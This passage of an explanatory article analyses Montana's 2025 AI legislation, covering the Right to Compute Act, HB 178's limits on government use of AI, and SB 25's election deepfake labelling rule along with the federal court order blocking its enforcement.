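# Montana's 2025 AI laws beyond the Right to Compute Act

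## The 2025 session and the Right to Compute Act

Montana's legislature meets in regular session every two years. In the 2025 session, which ran from 6 January to 30 April, it passed Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, which protects private computing from government restriction. It also passed five laws that restrict particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed all six that spring. The other five laws cover state and local government use of AI, misuse of a person's name, voice or likeness, and deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

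| Law | Subject | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 212 | Right to own and use computing resources | Sen. Daniel Zolnikov, Republican |
| HB 178 | Government's own use of AI | Rep. Braxton Mitchell, Republican |
| SB 25 | Deepfakes in election advertising | Sen. Janet Ellis, Democrat |
| SB 413 | Disclosure of sexually explicit synthetic media | Sen. Laura Smith, Democrat |
| HB 514 | Real or fabricated sexual images used to harass or extort | Rep. Jill Cohenour, Democrat |
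| HB 513 | Unauthorised use of a person's name, voice or likeness | Rep. Jill Cohenour, Democrat |
| HB 82 | Crimes against children, including computer-generated child pornography | Rep. Kathy Love, Republican |
| SB 67 | Vehicles with automated driving systems on public highways | Sen. Denley Loge, Republican |

The last two rows list laws related to the main six. Both appear in the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Montana Legislative Review* (2025), the official list of everything the session enacted, but neither has "artificial intelligence" in its title. HB 82 extends the existing offence of sexual abuse of children to computer-generated material. SB 67 sets rules for self-driving vehicles.

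Each new law gets a chapter number in the session laws. SB 212 is chapter 150, HB 178 is chapter 427 and SB 25 is chapter 541; the other three of the six main laws have higher numbers. SB 212 took effect as soon as Gianforte approved it. Montana statutes take effect on 1 October after passage unless the bill sets another date. The titles of HB 178 and SB 25 mention no other date, so both took effect on 1 October 2025. HB 513 took effect on 1 January 2026.

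### Who carried the bills

Republicans held the House by 58 seats to 42 and the Senate by 32 to 18, but Democrats sponsored all four bills on deepfakes and likeness. With every member voting, each bill needed at least nine Republican votes in the House and eight in the Senate to pass.

The cosponsors were mixed too. *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a set of slides Quinlan O'Connor wrote in 2025 as chief legal counsel of the state's labour department, lists them for four of the five restrictive laws (it misnumbers SB 413 as SB 414). Zolnikov, who wrote the Right to Compute Act, cosponsored HB 178, HB 513 and HB 514. Mitchell, the Republican sponsor of HB 178, cosponsored both of Cohenour's bills. Senator Kenneth Bogner, another Republican, cosponsored all four.

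Most significantly, Zolnikov cosponsored three of the restrictive bills. This suggests that the Act's own sponsor saw no contradiction between a right to compute and rules against particular abuses, although cosponsoring a bill takes little effort and he may have given the question little thought. His other bills that year support the same reading. The Montana Legislative Services Division lists him as sponsor of SB 163, which extended the state's genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology, and SB 297, which gave consumers new privacy rights against companies that hold their data. He also carried SB 265, which bars government bodies from using central bank digital currency. Together, these bills seem to reflect suspicion of powerful institutions, public and private, more than a general wish to leave technology alone.

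Gianforte's views are harder to establish than the legislature's reasons for SB 212, which appear in the bill's preamble. The enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers passed and sent to him, includes no statement from the governor, and the official review of the session doesn't give his reasons for signing any of the six bills. In Montana, a bill can also become law without the governor's signature if he does not veto it in time, so signing was a choice, but a small one. He may have concluded that the laws belong together, or he may have routinely approved whatever reached his desk. His signature fits both explanations equally well, so it should not count as a stated position on AI.

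### The right and the test

The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) presents computing as a source of growth and national security. It also notes that technology industry leaders have warned that some powerful applications pose high risks to public health and safety. It then objects that federal and state governments are proposing far-reaching restrictions on private computing, some of which may infringe constitutional rights.

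The legislature tied a right to own and use technological tools to the Montana constitution's existing guarantees of freedom of expression and the right to acquire, possess and protect property. Under the operative rule in section 3, a government action that restricts people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

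The definitions make this rule broad. "Computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks, cryptography and machine learning, and even analogue tools that help with any form of computation. "Government actions" include statutes, local ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices, if they restrict the common or intended use of those resources by an owner or the owner's invitees. However, the rule applies only to private use for a lawful purpose.

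Lawyers call the test in section 3 strict scrutiny. Courts normally uphold an ordinary economic regulation unless the challenger shows that it bears no reasonable relation to a legitimate aim. Under strict scrutiny, the government must instead show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more than that interest requires.

Suppose a county banned all data centres because their cooling fans kept the neighbours awake. The county would have little trouble with the first step, since the Act recognises nuisances from data centres as a ground for intervention. The second step would be much harder, because a total ban would restrict far more than the problem required. A noise limit would protect the neighbours' sleep and still allow quiet data centres.

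Courts already apply strict scrutiny under constitutional law, including to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the test matters to a law such as SB 25 whether or not the Right to Compute Act applies to it. In 2025 Montana wrote the same test into an ordinary statute for computing in general. A later legislature can amend or repeal that statute.

How much the statute adds depends partly on an awkwardly drafted clause. Section 3 applies to restrictions on private computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the clause is a description, every restriction on lawful private computing counts as an infringement and has to pass the test. If it is a condition, a challenger would first have to show that a restriction infringes one of the two rights, and the Act would add much less to what the Montana constitution already provides.

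The legislature's statement of intent in section 2 supports the broader reading because it refers to "any restrictions" and omits the qualifying words. But section 2 contains findings and the rule itself is in section 3, so a court could reasonably adopt either reading.

The Act's own sections also provide for no penalty, supervising agency or express right to sue. Its most obvious uses are to support someone already challenging a restriction and to give a city council's lawyer a reason to advise against passing one.

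### What counts as a compelling interest

Courts usually work out for themselves which interests are compelling. Here the Montana Legislature supplied a definition: a "government interest of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It added four examples and made clear that the list is open-ended:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
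- "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public";
- protecting individuals, especially minors, from people who distribute "deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content" with actual knowledge of what the material is;
- preventing or abating nuisances from the physical infrastructure of data centres.

The definition explicitly includes both deception of the public and harmful deepfakes, the concerns behind most of the restrictive laws passed in the same session. The legislators who voted for a right to compute had deepfake rules in mind and allowed for them.

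The Act's deepfake example covers people who distribute the material knowing what it is, and does not mention those who make it or who pass it on without knowing what it is. More importantly, being on the list only helps the government with the first half of the test, which is showing that a law serves a compelling interest. A badly drafted deepfake law could serve an interest that the Act names and still fail because it restricts more than that interest requires.

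The definition also blurs the two parts of strict scrutiny. Courts usually ask separately whether the government's aim is important enough and whether its means fit that aim. The legislature put part of the second question inside the first by building "less restrictive means" into the meaning of a compelling interest. This may not change outcomes, since the government has to prove both points anyway, but it lets challengers argue that a named interest stops being compelling once they can point to a less restrictive alternative.

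### The duty on critical infrastructure

Although the Act focuses on limiting government, it also contains one AI regulation. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, section 4 requires the deployer (whoever is using the system) to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The deployer must consider the framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (printed as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip for 42001), or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

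This is a light duty. The deployer does not need the policy until after deploying the system, so section 4 does not require anyone to consider an AI controller's risks before launch. The section sets no deadline and does not require the deployer to file the policy with anyone.

It also applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system designed and deployed to make a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define a consequential decision, but it excludes systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, a long list of everyday software from spreadsheets to spam filters, and chatbots whose acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An operator whose AI adjusts pressure in a pipeline might argue that the system performs a narrow procedural task, and it is unclear from the text whether the exclusion would apply.

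The Act takes its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from elsewhere in the Montana Code Annotated, the state's compiled statutes. According to the Montana Legislative Services Division's summary, HB 257 added broadband and wired communications to that definition in the same session. Telecommunications companies that let AI run parts of their networks may therefore also need the policy the Act requires.

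An earlier, more demanding version of the bill referred in its title to "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the legislature replaced those words with "a risk management policy" before final passage. The enacted law does not require a way to shut such systems down, though readers may come across the claim that it does because the old heading still appears in slides by O'Connor. The change matters because a policy helps only if people follow it, and it does not by itself give an operator the means to stop a system that goes wrong.

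### The interim study and federal pre-emption

Before going further, legislators also requested a study of AI between sessions, through House Joint Resolution 4 from Republican Representative Gary Parry. The study went ahead. According to O'Connor, it went to the Energy and Technology Interim Committee, with a plan to review Montana's rules on transparency and on civil and criminal liability for those who use AI, convene a panel on how state agencies use and regulate it, and hear from national experts. The study was staffed at 0.15 of a full-time post, or about six hours a week, which is enough to organise hearings and summarise other states' laws but hardly enough for original research into how the new statutes are working.

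The federal government could override some of these laws. The US House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which could have suspended at least some rules like Montana's. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal statute to displace such laws, with exceptions that included child safety and state governments' own use of AI, the subject of HB 178. The order cannot repeal a Montana statute by itself. Displacing one takes valid federal legislation, a rule made under that legislation, or a court decision.

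## HB 178: limits on government use of AI

HB 178, sponsored by Braxton Mitchell, restricts the use of AI by Montana's public bodies but not by private companies or individuals. The act bans four uses of AI, requires disclosure in two situations, and requires a human to review AI output that could affect someone's rights. It forms chapter 21 of Title 2 of the Montana Code Annotated, where *Prohibited use of artificial intelligence by government entity* (2025) repeats the four bans unchanged.

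### What and whom the act covers

The enrolled text of *HB 178* (2025) defines an AI system as a "machine learning-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, decisions, predictions and recommendations. This closely follows the definitions in the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law, except that both say "machine-based". O'Connor's slides show the three definitions side by side.

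The narrower wording appears to limit the act to machine learning software, which derives its behaviour from data, as chatbots do. A program appears to fall outside the act if staff have written all its eligibility rules by hand, even if it refuses thousands of applications a year and nobody checks them. There is a case for this wording, because a person can find a mistake in a hand-written rule by reading it, which is much harder with a trained model. But that does little to help someone the program has wrongly refused.

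The act applies to state officers and every "government entity", a term it takes from section 46-5-110 of the Montana Code Annotated, a privacy law about the location of electronic devices. The adjacent section, *Definitions*, uses the same term for any state or local agency, including law enforcement. HB 178's title also refers to state and local government, so the act almost certainly covers counties, cities and police departments.

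### Manipulation, classification and malice

Public bodies may not use AI for "cognitive behavioral manipulation". The act defines this as influencing people's thoughts, emotions, decisions or actions by deceptive, coercive or subliminal means, or by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, without their informed consent. A health department could still use AI to write an honest leaflet recommending flu vaccines. But an AI persona that police use in an undercover sting is meant to influence a suspect by deception, without the suspect's consent. The act exempts police investigations only from the disclosure duties, so on a literal reading the sting would be illegal, though legislators may not have noticed this.

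The act also forbids using AI to classify people by behaviour, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics if the result is unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact. A disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral burdens one group more than others. Classification by itself remains legal, so a tax office may use AI to sort returns by their risk of error, but it could violate the act if the model flags one ethnic group's returns far more often than others.

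Because this ban depends on results, an agency can break it without knowing, and the act does not require agencies to test their systems. The ban is also very broad because it protects any "actual or perceived differentiating characteristic", which the act does not define, and includes no defence for an agency with a good reason for the practice. Read literally, it could prohibit a model that flags older drivers for eyesight tests.

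The law bans using AI "for a malicious purpose" but doesn't define that phrase either. A court would probably give the words their ordinary meaning, an intention to do harm. An official who caused harm through carelessness would not violate the ban, and one who deliberately set out to harm someone would often be breaking another law already. The ban therefore adds little except in cases that depend on motive, which is hard to prove. An example is a police chief who has AI search a critic's posts for something to investigate.

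### Surveillance and facial recognition

The fourth ban covers AI surveillance of public spaces. It has exceptions for locating a missing, endangered or wanted person and for surveillance "in conformity with" Montana's facial recognition statute (Title 44, chapter 15, part 1).

Senator Kenneth Bogner, who later cosponsored HB 178, sponsored the facial recognition statute in 2023 as SB 397. According to Missoula Current, he based it on laws in Arizona and Oregon and considered the ban on continuous surveillance its main provision. Arizmendi explains in *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance* that continuous surveillance means monitoring public places or other parties' image collections to match faces against a prepared list. The Montana Code Annotated's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025) bars state and local agencies from doing this at all.

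The statute does allow some narrower uses:

- Police may use facial recognition to look for suspects, victims or witnesses in serious crimes. They need a warrant except in an emergency, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. Arizmendi adds missing people and unidentified corpses to the list of permitted searches.
- Other agencies may use facial verification, which checks that a person is who they claim to be. The Montana Code Annotated's *Use of facial recognition technology by state and local government agencies* (2023) requires them to produce a written use and privacy policy first.

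HB 178's second exception is odd because it permits surveillance that complies with the 2023 statute, which flatly prohibits continuous facial surveillance. The exception probably protects the targeted searches that the statute allows.

HB 178's exception for wanted people lets police use AI to search street-camera footage for a fugitive's red pickup. The exception does not lift the separate 2023 ban, so police still may not leave a system running that compares every passing face with a list of fugitives. A prosecutor could argue that the later law overrides the earlier one, but HB 178 does not explicitly authorise anything. It also does not define surveillance, so it is unclear whether a city may use AI to count pedestrians without identifying them.

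### Disclosure and human review

An agency that publishes AI-produced material without review by a qualified human must attach a notice that AI produced it. An agency must also disclose when it uses AI in an interface with the public, such as a chatbot, whether or not staff supervise the system. The act does not specify the wording or placement of either notice.

From its first version, HB 178 exempted published material that a qualified person had reviewed from its AI disclosure requirement. Press accounts made the requirement sound wider. *Conversations begin on government use of AI at Montana Legislature* (Murphy, 2025) reported that the bill required disclosure of AI in anything the government publishes, and *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sagner, 2025) described it similarly.

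Police officers investigating crimes do not have to make either disclosure if it may endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, put evidence or witnesses at risk, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial. The word "may" makes this a low standard, since the result only has to be possible, and the act does not require anyone outside the police to approve the decision.

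The human-review duty applies when AI produces a recommendation or decision that "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person". A "human in an appropriate responsible position" must review it and be able to change or reject it. The reviewer must be a state officer or public employee with reasonable training in the uses and limitations of AI and the authority to modify or reject that use of the system. Mitchell gave Sagner the example of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If AI finds an applicant ineligible, a human has to review the rejection.

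The act does not specify how careful the review must be, so a caseworker who approves 200 AI recommendations in an afternoon has arguably reviewed them all. The act also does not require the agency to finish the review before acting on a decision, although a review after someone's benefits have stopped would defeat much of the purpose.

An invented example shows how the duties work. Suppose a state agency that helps households with heating bills uses AI for three tasks:

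| Use of AI | Duty under HB 178 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers questions on the agency's website | Disclose that the chatbot uses AI |
| AI drafts a press release and staff review it | No disclosure, provided the reviewer is qualified |
| AI recommends refusing an application | A qualified employee must review the recommendation and be able to reject it |

Whether the agency must label the press release depends on who checks it. If the press officer has had no training in AI, the release needs a label even if she has checked every line. For the refusal, the agency has to review the recommendation but probably doesn't have to tell the applicant that AI was involved, since a private letter is neither published material nor an interface with the public. If the chatbot told the applicant that she didn't qualify, the agency would arguably have to meet both the disclosure and the review duties.

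### How the bill changed

The version Mitchell introduced, the Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 178* (2025), had the same structure as the final act but differed in some important details.

| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Banned but undefined | Banned and defined |
| Banned purposes | "Deceptive or malicious" | "Malicious" |
| Exception for locating people | Missing | Missing, endangered or wanted |
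| Police investigations | No exemption from disclosure | Exempt if disclosure may cause specified harms |

The police provisions followed an objection at the House Judiciary Committee's hearing in January 2025. (Murphy dates the hearing to 22 January, while the action log in Plural Policy's *HB 178* (2025) lists it a week earlier.) One person spoke for the bill and one against it. The opponent, Alex Sterhan of the Montana Department of Justice, described the department's opposition as "soft". He argued that the bill would limit law enforcement too much, that it was hard to set limits while the uses of these tools were still unclear, and that AI could help police cover a large rural state.

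Mitchell then requested amendments that defined manipulation, exempted police from some disclosures and widened the exception for locating people. The committee combined these changes in its amendment to HB 178, which allowed AI surveillance to locate a "missing, high-risk, endangered, or wanted person". The Senate later removed "high-risk" after its energy and technology committee considered an amendment from Senator Emma Kerr-Carpenter, a Democrat. The deletion was sensible because "high-risk" could describe either a vulnerable person in danger or someone police consider dangerous, and the second meaning would have created a large exception to the ban.

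Mitchell also had staff draft an amendment to House Bill No. 178 that would have replaced the classification ban with a ban on AI discrimination based on statuses that state law already protects in government services, such as race, religion, sex, age and disability. It would also have required agencies to analyse their operations for violations and start programmes to correct any they found. The legislature did not adopt the amendment. The enacted ban covers more kinds of discrimination, but agencies have no equivalent duty to look for violations.

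Montana Free Press' *House Bill 178* (2025) shows that most of the opposition came from Democrats. The House committee approved the bill 14 to 6, and all six opponents were Democrats. The full House passed it 88 to 11 in February, with ten Democrats against. After the Senate's changes, nobody in the Senate voted no on final passage, and only three House members, all Democrats, opposed the final version in April. Opposition could have fallen because deleting "high-risk" eased a worry about police surveillance, but the vote counts and one deleted word are weak evidence of legislators' reasons.

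### Enforcement

HB 178 sets no penalty, assigns no agency to enforce it and creates no express right to sue. Section 46-5-110, the privacy law from which HB 178 takes its definition of a government entity, does have a civil penalty, as the heading in Counsel Stack's *Location Information Privacy* (2026) shows.

The human-review duty may still have some force, because someone who lost a benefit could argue on appeal that the agency skipped a legally required step. But they would first have to find out that AI was involved, which the act does not guarantee. It is harder to see who would bring a case over an unlabelled chatbot or an unlawful camera system, or what they could win.

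Supporters do not appear to have answered this objection publicly. The criticism Murphy reported was that the bill was too broad, not too weak. The closest thing to a reply is a floor argument by Katie Sullivan, the House Democratic leader. Sagner reports that she said it was easier to limit a technology before companies and government commonly use it.

This is a reasonable defence of the simpler rules. An agency's lawyer can read the act before the agency launches a chatbot and insist on a label, even without the threat of a fine. The defence is weaker for disparate impact, which an agency can find only through testing that takes money and staff. The act provides no funding, and Montana Free Press lists no fiscal note (an official cost estimate) for the bill.

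### Since October 2025

No complaint, lawsuit or agency compliance report under HB 178 has come to light since the law took effect. State agencies are using AI, and the Montana Information Technology Board's May *Quarterly Report* (2026) lists about 50 AI projects and ideas at 14 agencies. The report does not mention HB 178, although Mitchell and his cosponsor Zolnikov both sit on the board.

Several of the projects probably fall under the act. The Department of Fish, Wildlife and Parks is piloting an assistant that answers questions about licences and rules. The assistant would need a disclosure if the public uses it. The department also uses AI to read and verify military orders in licence applications, and the Department of Environmental Quality has tested AI scripting to process certain water permits. In both cases, a qualified employee would have to review any AI output that could affect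 an applicant's rights. The Department of Corrections has tested AI that scans inmates' phone calls for investigative leads. The surveillance ban would not apply because prison phone lines are not public spaces, but a lead that could affect a prisoner's rights might need human review.

The state's AI office also held four training sessions on subjects such as AI safety and responsible use. These could help employees qualify as reviewers, though the board's report does not connect them to the act. In April 2026 an agency asked the state's security staff to analyse logs for AI misuse. The report does not describe the misuse, so it may be unrelated to HB 178.

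Some public bodies have adopted practices that match parts of the act without citing it. The state insurance commissioner's office (Montana CSI) tells users of its public chatbot, in its *Terms of Service*, that replies are automated. Missoula County's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), updated two months after Gianforte signed HB 178, is stricter in places. It requires attribution of AI-generated images and video and human review of all AI output before use, and it allows the county to discipline staff who break the rules. Taken literally, the review requirement would rule out a live chatbot, since nobody can review each reply before the user sees it. The Montana University System's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Use* (2026) is looser, directing campuses to discuss principles such as transparency and human discretion and to adopt practices that suit them.

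The legislature's AI study was a chance to check how agencies were applying HB 178. The staff outline attached to the Montana Legislature's *HJ 4* offered three sizes of study, and only the largest included writing an AI code of ethics for state agencies. The smallest, which went ahead, still included the panel on agencies' use of AI. The agenda for the November meeting of the Montana Legislature's Energy and Technology Interim Committee (2025), chaired by Zolnikov, listed one AI item, a talk by Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, and no agency report on HB 178. The resolution set a deadline of 15 September 2026 for the study and asked for the results to go to the 2027 legislature.

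## SB 25: deepfakes in election advertising and the court order against enforcement

SB 25 requires a label on certain deepfakes in election advertising (sections 13-35-801 to 804 of the Montana Code Annotated). Unlike HB 178, it carries penalties, and candidates invoked it within seven months after it took effect. In September 2026, a federal judge barred state officials from enforcing it against one political committee and its treasurer because the law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

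Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) came from the State Administration and Veterans' Affairs Interim Committee, a group of legislators that works between sessions. The bill's preamble calls generative AI a threat to free and fair elections and likens a deepfake to a video of someone speaking under threat. The sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, told a Senate committee that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana" but that people knew they were coming, according to Monforton and Schulman's (2026) *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the main court filing against the law. Monforton and Schulman acknowledge that several other states have passed similar laws.

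### What counts as a deepfake

Under SB 25, a deepfake must depict a candidate or political party, and its maker must intend to damage the reputation of that candidate or party or otherwise mislead a voter. A reasonable person must also either think it shows someone saying or doing something that never happened, or get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from it than from the original.

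The intent test excludes very little, because almost every attack ad aims to damage someone's reputation. Most disputes would be about whether a reasonable person would think the picture was real.

The definition also covers "synthetic media" made with generative AI "or other digital technology", so a picture that a designer altered by hand in a photo editor could count. However, the compulsory label attributes the editing to AI, so a campaign that used no AI would have to print a false statement to comply. This looks like a drafting mistake.

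### Who must use the label

The law applies to people and organisations "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor an advertisement. It doesn't define that phrase, which presumably covers candidates, parties and political committees but could equally describe the clerks who run elections. Someone who makes a fake video at home and posts it for free seems to fall outside the law, however many people watch it.

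A sponsor breaks the law if it "knew or should have known" that the advertisement was a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. This is a negligence standard, so a committee that buys a mailer from a consultant could be liable because it never asked how the consultant made the pictures.

The sponsor can avoid liability by adding a label. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) prescribes the wording. The label must state that the material "has been significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The format depends on the medium:

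- In print, the label must be in bold type of at least 12 points.
- On television and in video, it must stay readable throughout and fill at least 4% of the picture's height.
- Online, it must be large enough to read and visible without the user doing anything.
- In audio, it must last at least eight seconds, at the beginning or the end.

Satire and parody need no label, but the law defines neither. News programmes may show a deepfake if they make clear that AI may have produced it. Broadcasters may also air one if they are paid to or if federal law requires them to carry a candidate's advertisement. Advertising platforms are exempt if they tell buyers about equivalent labelling rules, and internet providers are exempt for content that others supply. These exemptions leave responsibility with whoever bought the advertisement, which makes sense because a television station cannot easily check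 whether a candidate gave the speech in a commercial.

### The 60-day window

The ban applies "within 60 days of the initiation of voting". MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) and Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* wrongly count the 60 days from the election itself.

The difference is about a month. Montana normally opens in-person absentee voting around 30 days before a general election. For the election of 3 November 2026, that is about 4 October, so the window opened around 5 August. Counting back from election day would give 4 September, which may be why Monforton and Schulman told the court that the enforcement period would open in September. Military and overseas voters get their ballots about 45 days before the election. If a court treated that as the start of voting, the window would have opened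 around 21 July.

It is less clear when the window closes. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes it as the 60 days before voting begins. On that reading, the law stops applying in early October, just as voters receive their ballots. But "within 60 days of" can also mean 60 days before or after, which would extend the law past election day into December. The longer window fits the law's purpose much better, but courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, which is a reasonable argument for the shorter one.

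### Lawsuits and penalties

A candidate, or the party representing that candidate, can sue to stop a violation. The court must put the case ahead of its other business if the harm is present or ongoing. The candidate must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of whether a claim is more likely true than not. A candidate who succeeds gets an injunction, legal costs and reasonable lawyers' fees without having to prove any loss.

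A candidate who also proves actual damages can recover them, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The statute requires proof of harm for both, although Monforton and Schulman's brief describes damages of up to $10,000 without any showing of actual harm.

The second route is a complaint to the Commissioner of Political Practices, the official who investigates campaign conduct. The consequences grow each time the Commissioner finds that a complaint has enough support:

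| Finding | Consequence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | Civil penalty from the Commissioner or county attorney | Set by existing campaign law |
| Second | Referral for misdemeanour prosecution | $500 fine and six months in county jail |
| Third | Referral for felony prosecution | $5,000 fine and two years in state prison |

The second and third referrals are compulsory, though the prosecutor still has to win a conviction. The law doesn't require a conviction or a waiting period between findings, so three findings about three mailers in a single campaign could lead to a felony referral. The first people accused under the law faced three complaints.

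### Flags, pronoun pins and a gas pump

Before the 2026 primary elections, Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee whose treasurer is former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent out mailers attacking other Republicans. Two of the targets were Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for a House seat near Bozeman, and Representative Eric Albus, who was running for the state Senate. According to Drew, the committee altered real photographs by digitally adding pride flags and buttons showing preferred pronouns. In the text, it accused the two of voting to fund a "woke agenda".

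The votes were real and were for House Bill 9, which funds museums, orchestras and other cultural bodies across Montana and passed the House 95 to 5 in 2023. Bartel, then a state senator, also voted for it. His lawyer, Matthew Monforton, said Bartel now considers that vote a mistake.

The third mailer criticised Representative Llew Jones over a gas tax increase. It showed him at a pump with money pouring from the nozzle and prices of an "arm" and a "leg".

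Carlson complained to the Commissioner, Chris Gallus, on 20 April, and Gallus's office wrote to Bartel on 29 April to say it was investigating, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Albus also complained. AI Challenge Watch says a candidate filed the third complaint too, while the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which, with Monforton, represents Bartel, attributes the complaints to candidates "and their political allies".

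Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and the county attorney for Lewis and Clark County in federal court on 6 May, arguing that SB 25 violates free speech and is unconstitutionally vague. Carlson was not persuaded, and told Drew that the law did not stop anyone from lying about her or altering her photo: "It requires them to disclose that they did and they didn't."

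On 17 July the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement while the case was pending. The day before the hearing on 21 August, Gallus filed a declaration saying that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) quotes his explanation that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records.

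The gas pump image is easy to accept as satire, since nobody would believe that Jones had found a pump that dispensed cash. The flags and pins are harder to accept as satire because politicians do pose with flags, and a voter glancing at the mailer could easily have believed that Carlson had. If an image that plausible counts as satire, the exemption could cover a large share of the fakes that worried the legislature.

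### Standing and mootness

Judge Susan Watters granted the injunction on 16 September. She first had to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a real stake in the dispute. In a free speech case, people can challenge a law before anyone prosecutes them if they plan to say something it arguably forbids and face a credible threat of enforcement.

The state argued that the mailers were so clearly satire that Bartel had nothing to fear. Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, answered that the law doesn't define satire, that the people who filed the complaints had evidently read it differently, and that it was "entirely unclear" whether images meant as political criticism would qualify. Watters sided with the plaintiffs. She found the fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints and Gallus's own actions,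 Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

She was right about this, at least on the public facts. The exemption may have protected Bartel, but only after almost four months under investigation and a federal lawsuit. A campaign facing a primary can't wait that long to learn whether its mailers are legal.

Watters also held that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not make the case moot. A court must drop a case as moot if later events leave nothing to decide. Adam Schulman, the institute's lawyer, had pointed out after the hearing that Gallus's declaration covered only the three existing complaints, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Bartel wanted to send new mailers before the November election, and any candidate could have complained about those.

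### Viewpoint discrimination

Watters held that SB 25 restricts speech based on both content and viewpoint. A law is content-based if officials have to examine a message to know whether the law applies, as they must to identify a deepfake of a candidate. A viewpoint-based law favours one side of a subject, and courts treat such laws with even more suspicion.

In their July brief, Monforton and Schulman argued that SB 25 forbids deepfakes that hurt a candidate and permits those that help. They contrasted a fake picture of Donald Trump playing professional football with one of him in a fascist's uniform. They slightly overstated the difference, because a flattering fake could still violate the law if its maker meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", for instance by inventing a huge crowd at a rally. But the law does treat criticism more harshly, because intent to injure someone's reputation is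 enough by itself, while a flattering fake requires intent to deceive. By the plaintiffs' account, the state offered no defence on this point.

### Narrow tailoring

Because the law is content-based, Watters applied strict scrutiny, the test the Right to Compute Act borrows. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, as did the plaintiffs. The law failed that test because it was not narrowly tailored to that interest.

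The plaintiffs had proposed several ways to protect elections with less effect on speech:

- Candidates can rebut a fake publicly.
- They can sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.
- Prosecutors can use Montana's existing law against coercing or threatening voters.
- The state can teach people to recognise manipulated media.

Some of these are weak substitutes. A defamation suit would usually end long after the election, and a law against coercing voters does not cover a fake confession from a candidate. Rebuttal is a better answer, but it works poorly against a convincing fake that appears the night before the polls open. But the state had to show that the alternatives would fail, and according to Monforton and Schulman, it did not contest the argument for rebuttal.

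The state relied instead on the 2024 robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice. The plaintiffs replied that New Hampshire had indicted the alleged organiser for felony voter suppression under ordinary law. That reply works for calls that discourage people from voting, but less well for a fake that only makes a candidate look bad.

The state's best argument was that SB 25 bans nothing outright. Ellis told KTVQ that the law "just requires disclosure", and the state compared the label to the sponsorship notices that the US Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* (2010). The label seems a modest demand, but it makes the speaker comment on whether the advertisement is true, while a sponsorship notice identifies who paid for it.

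One of Bartel's planned mailers criticised a senator named Dunwell for having "voted to raise the gas tax". The compulsory label would have stated on the mailer that it depicted conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", and a reader could reasonably conclude that Dunwell had never cast the vote. The label's length is also a problem, since eight seconds is more than half of a 15-second radio advertisement. A short, neutral notice that someone had altered the picture would avoid most of these objections, but it would still compel speech, and a court might reject it too.

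### Rulings in other states

Before Watters ruled, Judge John Mendez had struck down a similar California law, AB 2839, in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. That law covered deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025), and it required satirists to label their work. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez held that the law censored and compelled speech and was not the least restrictive way to protect elections.

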